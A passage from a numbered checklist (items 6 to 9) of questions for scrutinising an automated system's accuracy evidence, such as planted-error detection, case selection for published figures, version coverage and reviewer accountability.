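6. How many planted errors do they catch, and did the test include missing information as well as wrong statements?
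7. For any published accuracy or agreement figure, who chose the cases, and what counted as an error or as agreement?
8. Which version of the system does the evidence cover, and what change would make the organisation test again?
9. Who is responsible if a reviewer approves an output that turns out to be wrong?
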